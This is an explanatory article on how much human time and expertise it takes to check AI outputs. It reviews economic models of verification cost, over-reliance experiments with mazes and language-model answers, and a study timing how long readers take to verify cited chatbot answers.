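# The human cost of checking AI outputs as a measure of AI systems

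## What checking costs and how it can be counted

An employee at an insurance company receives a well-written report on flood risk from an AI system and has to decide whether it is good enough to use. That takes time and some knowledge of floods, and the decision may turn out wrong. A lawyer with an AI-drafted memo and a programmer with an AI-proposed software change face the same problem. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems, mostly record how often a system gets the answer right and seldom record how much time and knowledge a person needs to check it.

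Checking cost combines the human time and expertise needed to decide whether to accept an AI output with how often that decision is wrong. The checker is the person who decides, and an escaped error is a mistake that the checker accepts. Minutes spent and escaped errors are counted together because neither number means much alone.

Any measure of checking that counts only minutes will reward people for skipping the check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Two analysts get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand takes ninety minutes. One analyst reads the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst does much better on time, but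 the two wrong figures go out to whoever uses the brief.

A count of escaped errors can be just as misleading. A checker who throws away every AI report and writes each one by hand lets none of the system's errors through, but the system has saved no time. Less extreme checkers sometimes reject outputs that were fine. These false rejections take time because the work has to be redone, but they don't appear in a count of escaped errors.

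A checker's strictness is separate from their ability to tell good work from bad. In *Cognitive Technologies*, an article on pairing human problem solvers with machine advisers, David Woods (1985) borrowed this distinction from signal detection theory, the statistics of picking a signal out of noise. Sensitivity is the person's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. A checker who only becomes stricter catches more errors but also rejects more good work. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once takes a better checker, more effort, or an output that is easier to check.

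Checking time also depends on who does the checking. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), a commentary on AI in research, points out that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, and a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), an author structures an argument once, but every later reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it, so a small saving per check adds up across readers.

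*More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) uses a Bayesian model, one that updates a degree of belief as evidence comes in, to study staff who can inspect only a fixed number of claims. In that model, a successful partial check becomes less informative as the document grows. For example, suppose one claim in a summary is false and the checker has time for ten claims, picked at random. The chance of checking the false claim is one in two if the summary has 20 claims, but one in twenty if it has 200.

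### An invented example

Two hypothetical systems write the same kind of report, which takes a person 90 minutes to write by hand. System A gets 95% of its reports right, and a checker who spends 40 minutes on each report finds 70% of the bad ones. System B gets 90% right, and a checker who spends 10 minutes on each report finds 95% of the bad ones. When checkers find a bad report, they rewrite it by hand.

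| Per 100 reports (invented figures) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error | 5 | 10 |
| Minutes spent checking | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Minutes spent rewriting | 315 | 855 |
| Total minutes | 4,315 | 1,855 |
| Escaped errors | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Writing all hundred reports by hand would take 9,000 minutes, so both systems save time. System B saves far more, and fewer of its errors get past the checker, although it makes twice as many mistakes. Ranking the systems by accuracy would therefore put them in the wrong order. Of the 4,315 minutes people spend on System A's reports, 3,800 go to reading reports that are already correct.

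The calculations follow the accounting in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026). When a worker hands a task to an AI system, the expected cost is the cost of running the system, plus the cost of checking its output, plus the cost of doing the task by hand multiplied by the chance that the system errs and the check catches the error. Leaving out the running cost, the expected cost for System A is 40 + (0.05 × 0.70 × 90), or 43.15 minutes a report.

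The example assumes that checkers never reject a sound report and that a report rewritten by hand is always right. The first assumption leaves a wide margin, since System B's checkers would have to reject and rewrite more than 27 of its 90 sound reports before B became as expensive as A. The second leaves a thinner margin, because B sends back many more reports for rewriting, so human mistakes affect it more. If people get more than about one in six rewritten reports wrong, B ends up with more bad reports than A, though it remains much cheaper. Huang and colleagues include a success rate for the human worker, which they set at 75% in their illustration.

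The paper mainly examines how a checker's skill changes what people do. Workers in the model choose how much to delegate and how hard to check, and they differ in how reliably a given effort turns up errors. The gain from delegating is linear in the share of work delegated, so the best choice is normally to delegate everything or nothing. A small difference in checking skill can therefore move a worker from checking delegated work to not checking it at all. Strong checkers become more valuable to their employer once they have AI. Weaker checkers have a smaller stake in the result than their employer does, so they may sensibly delegate too much and produce worse results than they did without AI. This is theory with illustrative parameters, but it doesn't assume that workers are lazy or trust AI too much.

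### Why the question came up in 2025 and 2026

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that nobody worried much about the cost of checking at first because the first widely used AI systems produced things a person could judge in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. That changed with agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Meanwhile, the evidence on time saved had become hard to interpret. Lijo compares a 2023 experiment, in which programmers finished a small task in 56% less time with an AI assistant, with a 2025 one, in which experienced developers using AI tools from early that year took 19% longer. He argues that such figures mean little until someone also counts the errors that the work let through.

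*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper dated February 2026, gave the worry its most ambitious form. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system able to work across most kinds of task.) Its core is a comparison of two costs for every task in the economy:

- The cost to automate a task is the task's complexity, divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. It falls as either grows.
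- The cost to verify a task is the wage of an expert, multiplied by the time before the truth about the result comes out, divided by the expert's accumulated experience.

The delay in the second formula ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count it as a cost even when the active reading takes little time, because somebody has to answer for the result until the truth is known. Experience shortens the wait, since an expert can foresee how things will turn out, but experienced people charge more. If their pay rises faster than their speed, their checking becomes more expensive as they gain experience.

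A firm automates a task when the cost of automating it is below a worker's wage, and verifies the output when the cost of verifying it is below what the firm is willing to spend on safety. These two conditions divide work into four groups. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify are safe to hand over. Others are affordable to verify but not yet cheap to automate, and a few are neither. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Competition pushes firms to deploy AI on them anyway, and unverified output then enters the economy as if it were sound. Catalini and colleagues expect this last group to grow, because computing power keeps expanding while human time does not. They add that the supply of experts may shrink, since junior staff used to gain experience on the routine work that firms now automate.

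Much of this conclusion follows from the model's assumptions. The paper does not measure either curve. Its core model also treats verification as something a firm can or cannot afford, so it leaves out checks that are done but miss the error, which are half of what checking cost has to record. The argument does not imply that every checking cost must stay high, though. Catalini and colleagues name mathematical proofs and protein folding as fields where checking an answer is far cheaper than understanding how a machine reached it, and they expect better monitoring tools to shorten the delay elsewhere. Jane Wu presented the argument at a California state senator's town hall in July 2026, with slides titled *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*.

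### Verification debt

"Verification debt" is what builds up when people use output before anyone has checked it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported that Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, used the phrase about software in 2025. Programmers understand code as they write it, but when a machine writes the code, somebody has to rebuild that understanding during review.

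Celik and Al-Hashimi define the phrase more narrowly. In their account, debt starts when an AI system's unexamined idea goes into the design of an experiment or becomes a premise for another claim. Each later step that depends on the idea makes an undiscovered error more damaging and the idea's original basis harder to reconstruct. Delay alone creates no debt, so a researcher can leave a speculative idea unexamined for months, provided everyone can see that it is provisional. Debt means only that the grounds for relying on an idea are incomplete, and the idea may well be true.

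Celik and Al-Hashimi illustrate the scale with OpenAI's October 2026 release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts across 372 families of problems. The manuscripts had reached different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some. Since no field can check everything, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose "decision gates", points at which an accountable person must either see the critical claims checked or openly accept the remaining risk. They also suggest measuring the debt by the number of unchecked items, their age and how much else depends on them. Nobody has yet tested whether this helps.

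Catalini applies the same metaphor to the whole economy. *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, quotes him on hidden risk that piles up until "at some point, it'll come due". The comparison slightly understates the problem, because a borrower knows the size of the loan, whereas a firm does not know whether its unchecked output contains errors until someone checks it.

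### The person who answers for the machine

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had encountered this problem decades earlier in control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Two years later Woods, then at Westinghouse's research centre, imagined a typical "computer consultant" of the period, a machine that asks the user for data and then gives a solution that is usually right. The user can accept or override the solution, and is responsible either way.

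Woods doubted that a user who can only accept or reject a machine's answer has real authority. He thought such users risk a double bind. Some will always find grounds to distrust the machine and reject whatever it offers, which produces false rejections. Others will stop deciding for themselves and accept its answers, because the penalty for wrongly overruling it is too high, and errors will escape. A user could instead solve the problem independently and compare answers, but that takes as much work as having no machine.

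Woods quotes a complaint from chip design that engineers reviewing machine-written code would recognise. A layout program finishes all but five wires, and the engineer who must connect them does not know why the program put anything where it did, so he has to rethink the problem from the beginning. Woods wanted machines to supply evidence and leave the decision to the person. He also asked whether people would keep the expertise needed to filter another decision maker's solutions once they stopped practising the underlying task. He wrote that very little was known about what makes people good or bad at this filtering.

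### Whether the burden will shrink

A more hopeful expectation is that the need for human checking is temporary, because models will make fewer mistakes and machines will check what remains. The invented example shows how fewer mistakes could remove that need. If System A improved until 99.5% of its reports were correct, it would let through half an error per hundred reports without checks, as many as System B does with them. Even at 95%, whether A's reports are worth checking depends on how long errors take to fix later. Using A unchecked lets through 4.5 more errors per hundred reports than using B with checks, but saves 1,855 minutes, or about 412 minutes per extra error. If a bad report takes less time than that to fix, using A without checks takes less human time overall. Lijo's formal model of a worker who checks optimally also has an error rate below which checking is not worthwhile.

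The difficulty is knowing the error rate. By the statistical rule Lijo applies, someone would have to check about 600 reports on the same kind of task, and find no mistakes, to show with 95% confidence that a system errs in no more than one report in 200. Better models may also leave people with more to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that more capable models can help with verification, but note that these models also produce more material, often in fields where the researcher is not an expert.

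People disagree about machine checkers for a different reason, which is that a checking model built much like the model that wrote the output may share its blind spots. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checking of AI can then make verification look easy and plentiful while errors that both models miss go through. That objection has less force where an automatic test settles the matter, as when a program passes or fails its tests. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) sorts tasks by how new they are and how far a machine can check the result. For routine bug fixes, familiar and easy to test, human effort stays roughly constant however large the job. For standard reports, familiar but hard to test automatically, a person has to review the output, so the effort grows with its length. For new tasks, automatic checking lowers the human effort per unit of work, but the total still grows in proportion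 to the size of the job, because a person has to specify the new part and a test that rejects a wrong answer does not supply the right one.

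## Experiments on when people bother to check

A person who receives an AI's answer first decides whether to check it. Huang and colleagues' model predicts that a small difference in checking skill can change this decision, but its parameters are illustrative, so it can't show what people do. Experiments usually give people an AI adviser that makes mistakes at points the researchers have chosen, and count how often people accept the mistakes. The main outcome is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and a check would have shown that.

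For years, these experiments found that showing people an explanation next to the AI's answer did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Researchers tended to blame human psychology, for example the trust that an explanation inspires whatever it contains. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations were at fault. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people gain nothing by reading it, so they skip it and accept the answer.

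### Checking mazes

Their participants, recruited online, looked at a maze and picked which of four exits connected to the start. An "AI" suggested an exit. The researchers scripted its suggestions so that 80% were right, close to the 83.5% people got right alone in pilots. Some participants also saw the route the AI had supposedly taken. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

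Across five experiments with 731 people, the researchers varied how much effort a check took and how much it paid. The first (340 people) used mazes of 10, 25 and 50 squares a side, and half the participants saw the route highlighted on the maze. The second added 170 people who got the route in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze, which is much harder to follow. In the fourth, 114 people solved the largest mazes and earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

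| Change | Maze | Effect on over-reliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, no route | – | +3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Highlighted route instead of none | Easy | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) |
| Highlighted route instead of none | Medium | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) |
| Highlighted route instead of none | Hard | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) |
| Highlighted route instead of written | Medium | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) |
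| Highlighted route instead of written | Hard | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) |
| 50-cent bonus instead of one cent | Hard | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) |

The effects are on the statistical model's scale, which looks like log-odds, not in percentage points. If it is log-odds, the highlighted route cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze by a factor of nearly six, and the larger bonus by a factor of about two and a half.

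The pattern fits a cost-benefit account. A participant can solve the maze alone, check the AI's suggestion or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes no effort but sometimes gives a wrong answer. In an easy maze, being shown a route saves little work because solving the maze is already quick. In a hard maze, solving it alone takes a long search, but tracing a highlighted route is still fairly quick, so more people check. Following a written route takes so much effort that people who had one over-relied on the AI about as much as people who had no route.

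The bonus changes how much people gain from checking. Since the AI is right 80% of the time, checking can raise the chance of a correct answer by at most 20 percentage points. That is worth up to ten cents a maze at the high bonus and a fifth of a cent at the low one. The basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes, so someone who valued their time at that rate would spend up to 30 seconds checking a maze for the high bonus and under a second for the low one. But raising the bonus fiftyfold had a smaller effect than highlighting the route in the same experiment (−2.47). People probably had reasons besides money to get the answer right, and some said they enjoyed the mazes.

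A third, exploratory experiment tested how low over-reliance could go. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but this result is based on only 45 decisions, three from each of 15 people.

Mazes suit the theory unusually well because a line through a wall is a visible and conclusive mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tried a reading task, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped those studies early because no large effect appeared. They think five paragraphs were too easy to skim, and many participants reported skimming, but they reached this conclusion only after seeing the results. The reading studies therefore leave some doubt about how far the maze results apply to text, which is what most AI systems produce.

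### Pricing mental effort

The fifth experiment (76 people) used Cognitive Effort Discounting, a method that Westbrook, Kester and Braver introduced in 2013 to put a price on mental effort. A person chooses between a demanding version of a task for full pay and an easier version for less. The offer for the easier version goes up each time they choose the demanding one and down each time they choose the easier one. After several choices, it settles near the point where they have no preference. The difference between full pay and that offer is the price they put on avoiding the effort.

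In the maze version, the demanding option paid 100 credits, and the easier option, which came with the AI's route, started at 50. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29), and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one (10 to 28). In a medium maze 100 credits were worth ten cents, so the 19-credit difference is about two cents a maze.

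The direction of these results supports the account, but the amounts are less certain. The paper describes the demanding option in one place as solving the maze alone and in another as solving it with only the AI's suggestion. The printed formula for adjusting offers also doesn't match the paper's description, though this may only be a misprint. Under the formula, the offer to someone who always took the easier option would settle at about 33 credits instead of falling towards zero. The amounts also show that people value a clear route, but not that they use it to catch mistakes.

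### Which explanations let people check

Fok and Weld (2023) generalised the idea in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI's recommendation is correct. An accurate account of how the AI reached its answer may help engineers debug the system, but it does little for someone who has to accept or reject one answer. They compare useful explanations to the solutions of certain hard problems in computer science, which take a very long time to find but little time to confirm.

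They judge success by complementary performance, meaning the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Verification makes this possible even with a bad AI. Suppose an AI labels images correctly 10% of the time, and a person working alone does so 80% of the time. If the person could always tell when the AI was right, they would accept its answer then, label the rest themselves, and be right 82% of the time.

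The evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations neither let people verify the AI's answer nor produced complementary performance. Three more looked like successes, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The five clear successes came from a trivia game, questions answered from Wikipedia, the mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

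Most of the failures used explanations that show which inputs influenced the AI most, such as the words in a film review that led it to call the review positive. Fok and Weld point out that how well highlighting works depends on the task. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted biography, the reader can check the answer at a glance. But highlighted praise in a film review doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible. For some tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation could let the reader fully check the answer, because the outcome depends on things nobody knows yet.

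The table is weaker evidence than its neat split suggests, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies' results were public. Two of the studies used written explanations for multiple-choice questions about long texts, yet one is counted as a failure and the other as a success. The successful one was interactive, which may well be the reason, but the example shows how much the split depends on how the studies were sorted. A fairer test would have people rate, before anyone knows the outcome, how easy each explanation is to check.

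Direct rebuttals of the argument are hard to find, but the paper itself notes several limits. Verification comes in degrees, and it can be one-sided. In a maze, for example, a route through a wall shows that the AI's reasoning failed, but an exit might still be reachable another way. The paper also criticizes the usual way of scoring reliance, which counts every accepted mistake as a fault. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

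*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a score for verifiability. A judge says whether a model's answer is correct, both with and without seeing the model's reasoning. The score is the judge's accuracy with the reasoning, averaged equally over four groups: right and wrong answers, each split by whether the judge was correct without the reasoning. A judge who accepts everything scores 0.5, however accurate the model is. When 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems, they were correct 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it, a gap of about four judgements in 152. The reasoning did not detectably help them, perhaps because they could already solve most of the problems.

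For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used language models as judges. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to have lower scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder for the judges to spot. If human judges behave the same way, a more accurate model will make fewer mistakes, but people will be more likely to miss each one.

### Answers from language models

The maze experiments suggest that people should miss fewer errors when AI outputs are easier to check. Experiments with language-model answers support this when the AI supplies evidence, but over-reliance often grows when it supplies more of its own text.

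Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers written in advance, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. People agreed with 78% of the wrong answers when the answer appeared alone, 83% when it came with an explanation and 68% when it came with links. Links also raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 73%, so they did not simply make people more suspicious of every answer. People clicked a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases that had one.

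*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of checking effort. In the experiment, 162 people judged answers that an AI had extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. The table gives each group's averages. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from those averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

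| Help given | Seconds per judgement | Judgements correct | Answers accepted | Escaped errors | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but their speed and the kinds of mistakes they made did. People given the three paragraphs took over a quarter less time than people given the full article and accepted no more wrong answers, though they rejected more correct ones. People given the model's explanation saved more time but accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The gap was widest for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article.

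Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. This gave participants reason to trust the explanations too much, and a model asked for an honest verdict might have misled them less. The result still fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a reader can test an answer against a paragraph from the source, while a justification mostly repeats the answer.

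Showing people how uncertain a model is can also lead them to check less. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. Participants could check the answers by following links or searching the web, but didn't have to. They did less of this checking when the interface showed how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning. They did not agree with the model more often, and none of the displays reliably improved their accuracy. Checking took the same effort in every group, so people seem to have used the uncertainty scores as an easier substitute.

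All three experiments used answers prepared in advance, so the age of the models matters less to the results. Unlike the maze experiments, none of them changed the effort of checking while holding everything else fixed, because links, paragraphs and explanations differ in how trustworthy they look as well as in how long they take to use.

### When nobody asks for a check

When asked how they decide whether to check, people describe something close to a cost-benefit rule. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, and 51% said they do so selectively. One participant reported being more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when the answer seemed illogical, or when it fell outside their own knowledge. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 39% said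 high stakes prompt them to double-check.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes people who accepted a chatbot's answers although fact-checking tools were available, and others who "checked" an answer by asking the same chatbot again. Saving effort may not be the only reason people skip checks. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) suggests that some people may defer to an AI to shield themselves from blame for errors. Making checks quicker would do little to change their behaviour.

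An output that someone could check quickly may therefore still go unchecked. Timed tests, such as those that measure how long readers need to confirm a cited sentence, ask people to check, so they measure only the time taken by checks that happen. Irons and colleagues similarly excluded articles on which participants had barely opened the evidence. Suppose that readers who look at the evidence miss 19% of errors, as the group with three paragraphs did. If readers left to themselves look only a quarter of the time and otherwise accept the answer, they miss about 80% of errors. This example combines figures from different experiments, but it shows how much higher the miss rate can be when readers choose whether to check.

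Tests also tend to contain far more mistakes than everyday use of a good system. In these experiments, between 20% and 50% of the AI's answers were wrong. On the cost-benefit account, checking is less worthwhile when mistakes are rarer. With the 50-cent maze bonus, each check on an AI that is right 99% of the time is worth at most half a cent, compared with ten cents when it is right 80% of the time. Someone who traced every route in the experiment might sensibly trace none with the better AI. To learn how many errors people miss in ordinary use, researchers would have to plant a few mistakes among mostly correct answers and let people choose whether to check.

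## Timing readers who check cited answers

Chatbots and AI search engines often attach citations to their answers, but readers still have to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the sentence. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) reports how long people took to do this for several kinds of answer. In general, people took longer to check the kinds they found more useful.

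Worledge and colleagues began with a survey of 200 people. Those who had used both search engines and chatbots tended to prefer search engines for high-stakes questions, because they could see where the information came from. For lower-stakes questions they preferred chatbots, which were convenient and could tailor answers to them. A search engine shows passages from sources and leaves the reader to put them together, while a chatbot combines the information but makes its sources harder to trace. The researchers wanted to know what happens between these two extremes.

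### Five ways to write the same answer

They defined five kinds of answer, each allowing more rewriting than the one before:

- An extractive answer is a list of passages copied from sources, like a page of search results.
- A quoted answer strings together exact quotations with a few linking words.
- A paraphrased answer rewords the quotations, keeping all their information and adding none.
- An entailed answer may leave out details and draw conclusions, as long as everything in it follows from the quotations.
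- An abstractive answer may also contain claims that no cited source backs.

One of the study's questions asks whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer consists of four quotations that name the directors, Enrique Dawi and Reg Traviss, and describe Dawi as Argentine and Traviss as British. Readers have to work out that the answer is no, but each quotation is easy to check.

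The paraphrased answer rewords the same four facts, again without answering the question. It describes Dawi as "recognized for his contributions to Argentine cinema" and Traviss as known for his work in the British film industry. Neither description gives the man's nationality, which is what the question is about. A paraphrase should keep all the original information, but a reader would have to compare the wording closely to notice that this one doesn't.

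The entailed answer is no, in a single sentence that identifies Dawi as Argentine and Traviss as British. It is by far the most convenient of the three, but it cites only three of the four quotations and omits the one that describes Dawi as Argentine. The cited quotation about his film describes only the film as Argentine. The answer is right, but a reader who wants to confirm Dawi's nationality has to search the text around the cited quotations.

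An extractive answer to the same question would list passages of about 1,000 characters each, with the relevant facts somewhere inside. An abstractive answer could add facts about the films or their directors that appear in none of the passages.

### How the study timed a check

The study used 480 questions in four sets. The first set contained real Google searches, and the second contained similar searches with an instruction to explain the answer to a third-grader (age eight or nine). Questions in the third set needed facts from several sources, as the film question does, and those in the fourth asked for medical advice.

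Seven systems answered them. Five were the researchers' own versions of the five kinds of answer, all based on the same source passages. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer from these passages, then rewrote it as a paraphrased, an entailed and an abstractive answer. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google's Vertex software then looked for passages to cite. The seventh was Google's Gemini chatbot, as it worked in August and September 2024, with citations from its "double-check" feature.

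The researchers recruited 31 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Annotators had to pass a screening test and earned about $16 an hour. No annotator checked the citations for the same question in more than one version, because having already read the sources would have made the second check faster.

Annotators first rated how fluent and useful each answer seemed, on a scale from 1 to 3, without seeing its citations. They then went through the answer one sentence at a time, with the cited sources beside it, and their judgements gave three measures:

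- Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence.
- Citation coverage is the share of sentences whose citations together support every claim.
- Time to verify, or T2V, is the time an annotator takes to decide whether the cited sources support the whole sentence.

Precision can be high while coverage is low. One Gemini answer included the claim that a Lana Del Rey song came out in 2013 as part of the soundtrack of *The Great Gatsby*. The cited page confirmed that the film used the song, so the citation was precise. But the page did not confirm the rest of the claim, so the sentence was not covered. Automatic audits can estimate precision and coverage without human readers, but measuring T2V requires them.

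The study mainly reports relative T2V, which is an annotator's time on a sentence divided by that annotator's average time on quoted sentences. Suppose one annotator averages 20 seconds on quoted sentences and takes 30 on a paraphrased one, while a slower annotator averages 40 seconds and takes 60. Both get a relative T2V of 1.5. If the study compared only seconds, one kind of answer could look harder to check because slower annotators happened to get more of it.

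Dividing by the quoted time also helps because people get faster with practice. The GPT-4 + Vertex and Gemini answers came in a second batch a month after the first, and only 14 of the original annotators returned for it. They timed quoted answers again in that batch, which gave the new systems a fresh baseline. But a ratio doesn't show whether a check takes ten seconds or two minutes, which matters to a reader deciding whether to check. The times in seconds also rose as the answers became freer.

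### What the timer showed

Paraphrasing a quoted answer raised the time to verify (T2V) by over 40%, even though a paraphrase is supposed to contain the same information. Sentences from GPT-4 + Vertex took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones. Compared with the quoted answers, the GPT-4 + Vertex answers had less than half the coverage, at 43.4%, but their perceived usefulness was over 200% higher.

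An average on a scale from 1 to 3 can rise by at most 200%, so the researchers presumably rescaled the usefulness ratings, for example by counting the lowest mark as zero. The percentage increase depends heavily on where zero is set. People clearly preferred the freer answers, but the reported increase doesn't mean they found them three times as useful.

The table shows other differences between the answers. The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts of sentences that lacked full support.

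| Kind of answer | Average words | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences fully supported | Cited sentences not fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% | 8% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% | 12% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-4 + Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini (2024) | 48 | 1.00 | 17% | 44% |

Worledge and colleagues put Gemini's coverage at 15.0%, slightly below the 17% in the table, probably because they averaged over the four question sets. Both figures describe one feature of a 2024 product, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Gemini's coverage was low even then, given that Liu, Zhang and Liang found in a 2023 audit that several AI search engines fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed a citation.

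About 84% of Gemini's unsupported sentences had no citation, a fault readers can see at a glance. Cited sentences that lack full support take longer to catch, because the reader has to read the source to find the gap. They made up 3% of the cited sentences in quoted answers, 12% in entailed answers and 44% in Gemini's answers.

Unsupported sentences took longer to check, but they don't explain the differences in T2V, because freer answers still took longer when the researchers looked only at fully supported sentences. The number of citations isn't the whole explanation either. Gemini's sentences took longer to check than any of the researchers' own versions, even though Gemini never gave more than one citation per sentence. A likelier cause is that rewording gives the reader more to do. Besides checking that the material fits its context, as with an exact quotation, the reader has to decide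 whether the new wording means the same thing as the source.

Quoted answers had an advantage partly because annotators were told to trust that every quotation matched its source word for word. This was true in the study because software had matched the text. Someone using an ordinary chatbot has no such guarantee and would also have to compare the words. The 40% gap between quoted and paraphrased sentences therefore applies to systems that check their own quotations automatically.

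### How much of the cost comes from poor design

The entailed answers suggest that answers can be useful and still easy to check, so Gemini's low coverage was probably not needed to make its answers convenient. People rated the entailed answers about as fluent and useful as Gemini's, but the entailed answers had 85% coverage and people checked them faster. Gemini's answers were no better on anything else the study measured.

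The main difference is that the researchers' system chose its quotations first and wrote the answer from them, while GPT-4 + Vertex wrote the answer first and then looked for support, as Gemini did for at least some of its citations. A search for support can easily turn up a passage that shares words with the sentence but doesn't back it. Such passages accounted for about two-thirds of the genuine precision errors the researchers reviewed for GPT-4 + Vertex, and three-quarters of those for Gemini. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that plain English makes information accessible to a wide audience, and Vertex cited a page on how to write documents for the International Organization for Standardization.

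Some of the entailed answers' lead over Gemini comes from unequal conditions. For the medical and multi-source questions, the researchers supplied passages that contained the answer, while Gemini had to find its own sources. The researchers also had GPT-4 write each quoted answer ten times and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words, which would be slow and expensive in a commercial product. When the system had to search for sources, it declined to answer 44 of 300 sampled questions, compared with 13 for Gemini. Declining hard questions makes the remaining answers easier to support.

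The GPT-4 + Vertex result is harder to explain in this way. Vertex could cite the same supplied passages, yet fewer than half of the sentences had full support. Good sources alone evidently don't fix an answer written without them. Both systems used GPT-4 to write the answers, so the difference between them isn't due to one using a stronger model.

Better design did not remove the trade-off. Among versions with the same sources, people took longer to check the freer ones and found less support for them. The easily checked versions were less useful, which differs from the legibility tax, a loss of accuracy in models trained to be easy to check.

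### Which questions need rewriting

How much usefulness an answer loses by sticking to quotations depends on the question. In the samples the researchers reviewed, 410 of 554 quoted answers (about three-quarters) got the top mark for usefulness, and these were also quick to check.

The quoted answers that fell short did so for different reasons:

- For questions that needed several sources, over half of the low-rated answers listed the facts without drawing the conclusion, as in the film example. Paraphrasing didn't help with this, but entailed answers did.
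- For medical questions, 80% of the low-rated answers were too long. Asked how often a person with diabetes should test their blood sugar, the system replied with nine quotations, including a description of how a finger-prick test works. Here too, only the versions that could leave things out did better.
- For the third-grader questions, 72% of the low-rated answers were in the wrong style. One explained the Episcopal Church with the words "bicameral" and "synodical". Paraphrasing solved part of this problem, and the entailed version simplified the text further.

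When a quoted answer got less than the top mark for usefulness, the entailed version of the same answer got the top mark about 90% of the time. A system could therefore quote by default and rewrite only when a question calls for it. Worledge and colleagues similarly suggest quotations for lawyers searching case documents and free text for brainstorming. For tasks such as turning a conversation with a patient into medical notes, they suggest paraphrased or entailed text, but they think no current option is good enough, since the notes need both a new style and careful checking. They also suggest mixing styles within an answer and quoting sources for the important claims, but they didn't test whether a system can tell which claims are important.

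### What the timer leaves out

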